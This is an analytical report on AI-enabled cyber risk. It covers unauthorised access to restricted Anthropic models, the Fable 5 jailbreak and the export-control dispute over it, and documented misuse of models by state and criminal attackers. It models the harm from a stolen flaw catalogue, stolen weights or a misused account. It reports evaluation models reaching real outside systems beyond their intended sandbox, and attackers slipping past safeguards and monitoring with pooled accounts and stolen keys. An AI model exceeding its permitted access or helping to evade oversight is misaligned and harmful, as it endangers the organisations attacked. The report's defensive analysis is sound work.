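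Contractors who test models often work without the usual safeguards too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that models normally run without their cyber safeguards in cybersecurity evaluations. It covers four incidents in evaluations that a single partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Nobody intended this, but a dishonest employee of such a partner would have the same unrestricted model to work with.

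Anthropic had records of all four incidents but took a long time to find them. It disclosed three on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, so a fourth incident, from January, was not found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Someone who deliberately misused the same access would leave similar records, which could go unread for months.

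An approved user can hide misuse most easily, because the approved work already looks like an attack. When the user simulates an attack, the developer can't always tell from the requests who owns the target. A user could also use the model to find a flaw during legitimate work, then exploit it later with other tools. If victims reported the attack, the developer could search its records for accounts that had found the flaw. The search could identify suspects but wouldn't prove who was responsible, since someone else might have found the same flaw independently.

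An ordinary customer starts with much less access than an approved user. Even a customer who gets past a filter usually gains only a particular kind of answer, not an approved user's full access.

### The Mythos Preview access case

*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies would get the model. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter, and the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

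The forum was a Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group located the model by combining that member's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment and training company.

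Other accounts differ in emphasis. The Next Web says the group got in mainly through a lucky guess at the model's web address, based on how Anthropic had named others, with the contractor's employee involved "at least in part". *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) combines the two versions, saying that the contractor's access got the group close and the Mercor material helped it guess the rest. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the employee shared the model with colleagues, which would make the incident more a problem among the contractor's own staff than a break-in by outsiders. All four articles draw on Bloomberg's report, so their agreement on the main points isn't independent confirmation.

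The group's motives are also uncertain. It reportedly said it was curious, and it used the model for simple tasks such as making websites. But SiliconANGLE reports that it avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Both could be true. If the second is, the risk of detection deterred the group from requesting help with cyberattacks, though apparently nobody noticed its website requests.

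Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. In its April statements, Anthropic neither confirmed that claim nor explained how it had missed two weeks of use. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its article.

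The closest later finding is Anthropic's September report that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026. That fits the group's claim that it attacked nobody. The report doesn't rule out other unauthorised users who made only harmless requests, or who saved what they learned for use elsewhere.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in if a "random Discord online forum" could. A capable intelligence service could have tried the same route, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had.

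### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Seven weeks later the US government acted on such worries. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. A small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards meant to keep people from using it for cyberattacks.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

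The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify software flaws, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration about it. A second reason was the White House's suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

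The only public source for that suspicion is one unnamed person. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the order. The order may have covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5 partly because of this suspicion, or because they are the same model.

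David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. He said the government had received a warning about the jailbreak and asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the risk wasn't serious and refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Sacks's post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic had always put safety first but this time put its consumer product ahead of safety.

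In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that Anthropic's conduct had damaged trust. Officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, so they expected it to respond quickly. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. No record of the calls is public, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

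The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Fox Business reported that the jailbreak unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it narrow and said it had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop every leading developer from releasing new models, but it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

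Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since given the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all eight could produce the same demonstration. If so, the safeguards had let something through, as the government said, but Anthropic was right that an attacker would have gained almost nothing from it.

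Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) summarises the letter's argument that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do the same things, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. Stamos said that Fable 5 could not be told to find every flaw in the Linux kernel, and that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* counted 42 signatures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* later counted 54. The signers disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all, but agreed that any controls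 should follow an open, scientific process.

The signatures carry less technical weight than their number suggests. One signer, Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. Anthropic had given Moussouris the paper and asked for an assessment. Moussouris found that Amazon had tested the models on code with publicly known or planted flaws, and concluded that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making its models worse at repairing software. This is the best outside evidence on the jailbreak, though it comes from someone Anthropic chose.

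Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

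Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

A nationality rule is a weak defence against the kind of access described in April, whatever the truth about the China-linked group. The forum members used a contractor's credentials, and a foreign spy would likewise pass as American by using an American's account.

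### What attackers have done with AI models

Publicly known cases of real misuse involve ordinary accounts and stolen ones. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, and it described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and considered it a fundamental change in how hackers use AI, because the attackers had the model carry out attacks rather than just advise them. A state group would have had skilled people anyway, so the case is weak evidence of what beginners could do.

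Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker it investigated now works this way. Anyone can download software that organises the steps of an attack and hands them to a model. All the cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker at hacking than Mythos.

| Attacker | Known scale | What the model helped with |
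|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | more than 20 organisations targeted | rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | data from about 200 customers of one software provider, among other thefts | searching victims' systems and copying data |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | about 50 organisations targeted | finding flaws in security products and network equipment |
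| One French-speaking political activist | at least 14 of 42 targets breached | building tools and a searchable store of stolen personal data |
| Russian-speaking criminal | about 30 AI companies attacked in four days | repeating one successful attack with small changes |

The Chinese-speaking group matters most for the catalogue because it was building one, and it needed neither stolen weights nor a restricted model to do so. It used automation to examine network equipment software around the clock, write exploits and test them on laboratory copies. In a month, one workflow produced more than a dozen findings that Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days. Some may have been false alarms, but the group did confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product.

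The activist's campaign is the clearest evidence about how much skill an attacker needs. One person broke into parties, media outlets and their software suppliers, in part through an undocumented WordPress flaw. Anthropic judges that campaigns like this would have needed a team a year earlier, and that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication. The judgement is plausible, but Anthropic can't rerun the campaign without AI to measure the difference. Its report also doesn't give a success rate for beginners, and it mostly leaves out attackers who failed because it selected the most notable cases.

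Speed is easier to document. In one ShinyHunters case, attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But almost none of these operations depended on a new technique. The attackers mainly used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. In several of the worst cases, a person directed every step. Anthropic thinks commentary on AI focuses too much on exploits, since models also speed up all the other stages of an attack.

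The newest models had barely improved in laboratory tests of evasion, but the Russian group's AI agents did get its malware past security products. They checked whether the products recognised the malware and, if so, changed it until they no longer did. This defeats tools that look for known malicious files. A security team that watches for unusual behaviour on its network would probably be harder to evade.

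Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes Google's best-known case, an exploit for a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The exploit was the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that Google believed was developed with AI.

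Google inferred the AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It was highly confident that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, and did not think the model was its own Gemini. The flaw let an attacker bypass the second login step, but only with a valid username and password, which limited its usefulness. Google never identified the model or the account, so no developer had an account to shut down. A more careful criminal could also have removed the notes that pointed to AI.

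### How well do developers spot misuse?

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make tools for attacks. These figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many it missed.

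Misuse through stolen accounts can continue for weeks. Customers' software identifies itself to a model with an API key, a kind of password, and people often leave these keys exposed in public code. The ShinyHunters criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others, and the activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them. The requests appeared to come from the keys' real owners, who also paid for them.

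Other attackers spread their work over many accounts. The Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked group use software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection. Another tried a program that automatically signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them. A developer that looks at each account separately may see only a small, innocent-looking part of an attack, and banning one account leaves the attacker with many others.

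Criminals also want the restricted models. The Russian-speaking attacker who targeted about 30 AI companies was looking for a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker had already taken production keys from an AI industry supplier by manipulating its automated testing system. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model and that all of them failed. In April, by contrast, hobbyists succeeded on the first day. Both attacks targeted a supplier rather than Anthropic's own network.

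### Vetting, filters and records

OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted security workers more access than the public gets. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers specialised models. At the middle level of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the safeguards blocked none of the test attacks, so the company's protection there consists mostly of knowing who the users are and watching what they do.

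Vetting an organisation doesn't vet each of its employees for their whole careers, and it gives no protection once someone else has the password. At most, it can attach a real name to a dishonest employee's requests, which should deter people with a job and a reputation to lose but will deter a spy much less.

For everyone else, Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the suspicious ones. They sort requests into harmless, clearly harmful (such as building a chain of exploits) and ambiguous (such as looking for flaws, which a defender might need to do). Fable 5's classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, many that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers is therefore likely to unlock only requests in this margin. When the classifiers block a request, the older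 Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice.

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It tries to limit each one to a single behaviour and to make universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, very hard to find. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, and nobody had reported one by 30 June, but Anthropic thinks somebody will eventually find one.

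The June dispute might have gone better if the two sides had agreed beforehand on how to measure a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. The government might have disputed that score, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

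Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse that its filters miss. Companies with secrets of their own dislike this, and Anthropic admits that the rule has hurt its standing with customers. In September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes as a combination of automated monitoring and zero data retention. This suits customers better, but the monitoring has to detect an attack as it happens, because no transcripts are kept for later review. Anthropic found the January incident at its evaluation partner by rereading old transcripts.

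The safety margin in Fable 5's filter also affects honest researchers, because someone checking a program they maintain for flaws makes the kind of request the filter treats as ambiguous. According to the open letter, security specialists were joking about the refusals on the day of its release, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. The company has published how often the new filter blocks Amazon's technique, but its June announcement doesn't include how often the filter blocks legitimate work. Researchers can apply for verification, but newcomers lack the required record of reporting flaws. Researchers can also switch to a freely downloadable model such as GLM-5.3, as can an attacker whose account Anthropic has closed.

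## Which does more harm first: a stolen catalogue, a stolen model or a misused account?

A stolen catalogue would probably do the most harm in the first days, because somebody has already found the flaws. A stolen model takes longer to set up, but it can keep finding new flaws long after the catalogue is out of date. A misused account gives results almost as quickly as the catalogue, but only until the developer closes it.

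No theft of an AI developer's catalogue or restricted weights is publicly known, so much of this comparison relies on laboratory tests and thefts from other companies. Italics in the table mark inferences. A flaw counts as usable once the attacker has a working exploit for it.

| Route | What the attacker gains | Time to first usable flaw | Do safeguards apply? | Can the developer see the use? | Can the developer cut it off? | What else the attacker needs |
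|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen catalogue | a fixed list of flaws | *hours to days* | no | no | no, the flaws need patches | exploits and targets |
| Stolen weights | a source of new flaws | *weeks or longer* | only trained-in refusals, which a thief can weaken | no | no | *many chips, software to run the model, engineers* |
| Borrowed or stolen account | the model, at that account's level of access | *about a day* | yes, at that level | yes, if it looks | yes | *a way to pass as the real owner* |
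| Approved user | a restricted model with fewer refusals | *about a day* | partly, with much reliance on monitoring | yes, if it looks | yes | *a believable defensive purpose* |
| Insider | perhaps the catalogue, an unrestricted model or both | *hours to days* | often not | only where it keeps logs | access yes, copied files no | *a way to take the results out unnoticed* |

An employee who could reach both the catalogue and a model without safeguards would be more dangerous than any of the others, but few employees probably need both for their work. Attacks can also happen without a thief or malicious user, as in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI attacked an outside company.

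### The first day, month and half-year

This section compares three hypothetical thieves who succeed on the same day in November 2026. One has a copy of Anthropic's catalogue, one has a restricted model's complete weights, and one has the login to an approved user's account. Each has a few skilled helpers, and nobody notices at first. What follows is inference, except where a source reports a test or a case.

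On day 1, the catalogue thief has the 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch, plus up to 4,147 confirmed ones that maintainers don't know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, found that skilled people had needed a median of 22 days to develop each exploit it examined. But Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the ExploitGym flaws in two hours each, and the free model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good on Chrome flaws. The thief could therefore have a first working exploit within a day.

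The thief could have tried every entry by day 30. At two hours per flaw, 100 copies of a model could get through all 4,458 reported flaws in four days. If 17% of the attempts worked, the thief would have more than 700 exploits. The real number would probably be lower, because ExploitGym switched off some defences and the catalogue contains many minor flaws.

Meanwhile, the maintainers keep releasing patches. If they worked at a steady pace and fixed half of the flaws in about eight months, roughly 4,100 of the 4,458 would still be unpatched on day 30 and 2,700 on day 180. Only a thief with lasting access, like the intruder at Mozilla, would get new entries to replace the patched ones.

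The thief with the weights probably has no usable flaw on day 1, because the model isn't running yet. Finding chips and getting the software to work could take weeks, or months without the developer's own code. Once the model is running, it can find and exploit flaws quickly. *Claude Mythos #2*, a newsletter commentary that quotes Anthropic's launch material at length, reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote a working exploit after several hours of scanning. In a wider search, the model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It gained full control of ten fully patched programs and caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds. A thief who repeated that search by day 30 would have about ten strong starting points, far fewer than the catalogue thief.

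By day 180 the thief could have used the stolen model to build a new catalogue. Its entries would be worth more than stolen ones because nobody would have reported those flaws to maintainers. The thief could also choose which software to search, including programs whose source code is secret, since Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program. But by then the best downloadable models, which AISI put 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, might have caught up with the stolen one.

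The account thief could ask for an exploit in the evening and have it the next morning, as Anthropic's engineers did. According to *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic monitored its partners' use of the model at launch but did not block their requests, so little would have stopped a thief using a partner's account. The developer may well have closed the account by day 30, since use lasted two or three weeks in the Mythos Preview and ShinyHunters cases.

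The thief would keep whatever the model had found by then. But if the developer stores requests and answers, it could use them to warn the makers of the affected software, which it couldn't do after a theft of weights. By day 180, the account thief might have few unpatched flaws left.

The catalogue is therefore the greatest danger on day 1 and probably still on day 30. Whether the weights are more dangerous than the catalogue by day 180 depends mainly on how much hardware the thief has and how fast the maintainers patch the flaws.

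### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A stolen entry is worth less to a thief who would soon have found the same flaw anyway. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this kind of rediscovery happens and got quite different results.

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 zero-day exploits from a private group of researchers they call BUSBY. The underlying flaws stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

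The 5.76% figure compares the flaws one group kept secret with those other people made public. It doesn't measure how many of the same flaws a second secret group held, which matters more to a government deciding whether a rival knows them too. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge this and think the overlap between two secret groups could be higher or lower than 5.76%.

The 6.9-year average life also implies a higher rate: if the risk of disclosure were constant, about 13% of flaws would become public each year. The two results use different parts of the data, because the average comes from only the 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear fate. The often-quoted 6% is therefore at the low end of what the study supports.

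*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws and found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% (two of 57 flaws) for the encryption library OpenSSL. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

Those are corrected figures. The first version, from July 2017, had put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year, according to Naked Security. Later that month Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes. Many of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or were repeat reports from the same person. The first version had also applied its rate to an estimate of the NSA's secret stock, although nobody outside the agency knows what kinds of flaws it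 keeps. A quick recount gave 6% to 9% for Chrome, and the revised paper in October gave 10.8%, so the result depends a good deal on how one selects and counts the reports.

Even the corrected rate may be too low. The count mostly stops when a patch comes out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already fixed. Records are also incomplete. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one. On the other hand, both finders in this study had to report the flaw, and the rate may be lower for flaws that intelligence services keep secret, because those may be harder to find.

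Since then, many more people have started searching, often with the same few AI models. In the spring of 2026, open-source developers compared experiences in an online discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, the period when those involved agree to keep a flaw secret until patches are ready. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel developer, was seeing duplicates within a few days. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs had been reported more than once.

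The Decoder reports an extreme case in which ten people had already reported a flaw to an online shop in the six weeks before Himanshu Anand did. Anand told the shop in April that customers could complete a purchase without paying. A flaw like that is probably much easier to notice than one deep inside an operating system.

One participant in the online discussion disagreed. They had reported a dozen or so flaws to a large project, and nobody there had yet called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence, because busy maintainers may not have answered. But the developers who reported many duplicates were also describing impressions, and none of them published a count.

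In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 publicly known flaws that their company's AI system had found and asked ten small, cheap models to find them again. The models received the right files but no description of the flaw, and each made four attempts. The best model found 65 of the flaws, and all ten together found 85. Three inexpensive models together found 70, at a total cost of $66.

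When the models also received a short briefing on the code, every model found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Nine of those 11 were in C, the programming language of much operating-system and encryption software. The test also overstates the models' ability, because an AI had already found every flaw on the list and a real searcher has to work out which files to examine. The flaws were also public, so they might have been in some models' training data.

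David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested models on six systems-software flaws that Mythos Preview had found or probably found. They too gave the models the right file, but the success rates were much lower. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 of 18, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. Four of the six successes were for the same FreeBSD flaw. No model found the H.264 flaw in FFmpeg that people had missed for 16 years.

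These results probably understate what a thief could do in December 2026. The models had at most 15 minutes for each stage of an attempt, and stronger ones have since come out. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to a version dated May 2025, so the model may already have been old when they tested it. Still, the two tests together suggest that attackers will soon find many of the easy flaws in a catalogue on their own, while a thief could remain the only attacker who knows some of the hard ones in operating systems for much longer.

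### How much exposure does a theft add?

A simple model shows how patching and rediscovery limit the damage. Suppose a thief steals N flaws. Maintainers patch each one at a rate of m a year, and the thief would have found each one independently at a rate of r a year. The theft gives the thief an advantage on a flaw until one of those two things happens. If both rates are constant, that takes 1/(m + r) years on average, so the theft adds:

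**N / (m + r) flaw-years of exposure**

One flaw-year means that the thief knows about one unpatched flaw for one year that they would otherwise have spent without it.

For Anthropic's catalogue, N could be the 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch. Suppose m is 1, meaning a patch takes a year on average. The theft then adds about 4,206 flaw-years if r is 0.06, roughly the yearly overlap Ablon and Bogart found, and about 1,858 if r is 1.4.

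At a rate of 1.4 a year, the thief would independently find about 29% of the flaws in 90 days and 75% in a year. The 90-day figure roughly matches Bagnall's "maybe a third" if a report to Samba stays open for about three months. Bagnall gave no period, so 1.4 is only an illustration.

| Average time to a patch | m | Added flaw-years if r = 0.06 | Added flaw-years if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two years | 0.5 | 7,961 | 2,346 |
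| one year | 1 | 4,206 | 1,858 |
| three months | 4 | 1,098 | 826 |

Faster patching helps at any rediscovery rate. If patches arrive within three months, it also matters much less whether the thief could have found the flaws alone.

The figures are lower for r = 1.4 because the attacker was already much more dangerous before the theft. With m at 1, a thief with the catalogue has about 4,458 flaw-years' worth of unpatched flaws at either rate. Without the theft, the same person would have had about 252 flaw-years at the low rate and about 2,600 at the high one. The lower figures don't mean that the world is safer, because other attackers with similar models would be just as dangerous without stealing anything.

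The model makes several assumptions that are only roughly true:

- **Rediscovery.** Published studies count flaws that anyone at all reported. One particular thief would usually find fewer, unless that thief had a strong model and searched the same software.
- **Equal flaws.** In reality, some flaws are easy to find and others hard. If half had a rate of 2.74 and half 0.06, the average would still be 1.4, but the theft would add about 2,700 flaw-years instead of 1,858. The hard flaws stay exclusive for a long time.
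- **Patching.** The formula treats everyone as protected on the day a patch comes out, although many users install it much later. It also assumes that the theft doesn't change the pace. If the developer discovered the theft, maintainers would probably hurry.
- **Reports.** The 4,458 flaws exclude up to 4,147 that Anthropic has confirmed but not reported. Maintainers can't start fixing those until they hear about them, so a theft would add more exposure per flaw.

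Stolen weights increase r for any software the thief decides to search, whereas a stolen catalogue gives the thief a list of N flaws. Someone who stole both would gain less than the sum of the two separate gains, because the model would find some of the flaws already in the catalogue.

### Why a thief might use only a few of the flaws

A flaw-year measures opportunity, and most opportunities would probably never lead to an attack. Criminals already have plenty of n-days and stolen passwords, so they can attack without a secret catalogue. The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were hijacking servers with a Linux flaw called Copy Fail within days of its publication in late April 2026.

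According to Ablon and Bogart, attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep their patches up to date, since known flaws are enough against the rest. The extra danger from a stolen catalogue would therefore fall mostly on well-protected organisations. A company that takes six months to install updates is already exposed to many attackers, though the catalogue would let the thief in even after the company had installed them all.

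Ablon and Bogart suggest that an attacker may need only a few flaws in reserve for any one product, because each tends to last for years. A fiftieth flaw in the same browser adds little while the first still works, so a catalogue that covers hundreds of projects is more useful than an equally long list for one program.

Many entries are also minor, such as the 44 of 45 curl findings that the model rated low. Some of these could still help a thief, because an attacker with skill and time can chain less severe flaws into one serious exploit, as Herr and Schneier point out. But building a chain takes more work than using a single critical flaw, and a patch for any link can break it.

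Using a zero-day also risks revealing it, as the NSA probably found, but the size of that risk is unclear. None of the vulnerability researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed that a customer's use had exposed one of their flaws. They said most of their exploits stopped working because someone had changed the code for other reasons. But the researchers could easily have missed cases, because customers don't tell them when or how they use an exploit.

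These limits make a thief unlikely to launch thousands of separate attacks. They protect much less against one very bad attack, which can need only a single exploit for widely used software, as WannaCry did.

### Use them now or save them?

Some governments and criminals have kept zero-days for years, waiting for a target that justifies the risk of using them. An online post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, asks whether Project Glasswing gives them a reason to stop waiting. If AI is about to find and patch these flaws, the holders might use them while they still work. That would make the months after the launch of Mythos Preview unusually dangerous, even if nothing were stolen from an AI developer.

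A simple example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that a holder could use a flaw today or wait a year for a target worth twice as much. If 6% of such flaws become public each year, the flaw has a 94% chance of lasting, so waiting is worth 1.88 times as much as using it today (0.94 × 2). If each flaw is instead discovered an average of 1.4 times a year, the chance falls to about 25%, and waiting is worth only half as much as using the flaw now. The later target would have to be more than four times as valuable to justify the wait.

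The post also gives reasons why this may not happen. Some targets may be so much more valuable than ordinary ones that waiting still makes sense. AI may also mostly find flaws other than the best ones human experts have collected. The low results on systems software flaws in David and Gervais's test give this some support, but Mythos Preview itself found all or most of those flaws, so someone holding similar ones has little reason to expect AI to miss them.

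Holders who expect to get a strong AI model soon may also feel less urgency to use their flaws, because they can replace any they lose. But easy replacement could just as well lead them to use flaws sooner, since they have less reason to save them. The post's final objection is that AI's progress in cybersecurity was foreseeable, so well-informed holders may have started using their flaws earlier. The writer has no substantial background in cybersecurity and offers no data on whether attackers have changed their behaviour.

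Someone who has stolen an AI developer's catalogue has more reason to use the flaws quickly than an intelligence service with an old zero-day. The service can hope that nobody else knows about its flaw, but the thief knows that the developer has the whole catalogue and that maintainers have already received many of the reports. Criminals who want money would probably attack as many victims as possible before the patches arrive. A spy service with the stolen catalogue might use only a few of the best flaws, since a sudden wave of attacks through its entries could reveal the theft and lead maintainers to patch the rest sooner.

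## Why do fixes take so long, and which flaws cannot be fixed quickly?

The harm a stolen catalogue can do depends largely on how long its flaws stay exploitable. After a flaw is discovered, different people usually have to triage it and then write, test, release and install a fix. In May 2026 Anthropic described verifying, reporting and patching flaws as the new limit on progress in software security.

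### Where the time goes

Reviews of possible flaws already lag far behind their discovery. Anthropic's list of candidate findings grew from 23,019 in late May to 37,966 in early November, or about 90 a day, though the later figure covers more Claude models, which may explain part of the growth. By early November, its six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates. Maintainers then have to check each report again, and open-source projects also receive large numbers of low-quality reports written with AI, which make the good ones harder to find.

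Anthropic said in May that patches for high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to write. That average can only include flaws that already had a patch, and at the time maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported. The slow cases were still open, so the true average must be longer. A few slow cases can matter a great deal, as they did at Mozilla.

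Companies can often fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers can. Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic found in several months. Anthropic says this is mainly because open-source fixes usually require volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Those customers may also have had easier flaws to fix.

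Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic now promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt.

Slower reporting helps an overworked maintainer, but it keeps more flaws in Anthropic's catalogue, where 827 confirmed severe ones were already waiting in May. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the shorter deadlines that begin in January 2027. A maintainer will have 30 days to fix a severe flaw, plus 14 more on request if the work is going well. A project that received 40 severe reports at once would have to finish more than one patch a day to meet the 30-day deadline.

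Maintainers then test the patch, because a change to a widely used library can break the programs that depend on it. Careful users test it again on their own systems. Published figures tend to combine testing with the stages around it. For example, the median of 19 days between a public Firefox fix and its release includes any testing Mozilla did in that time. Windows Autopatch spreads an update over a week partly so that problems show up on a few computers first.

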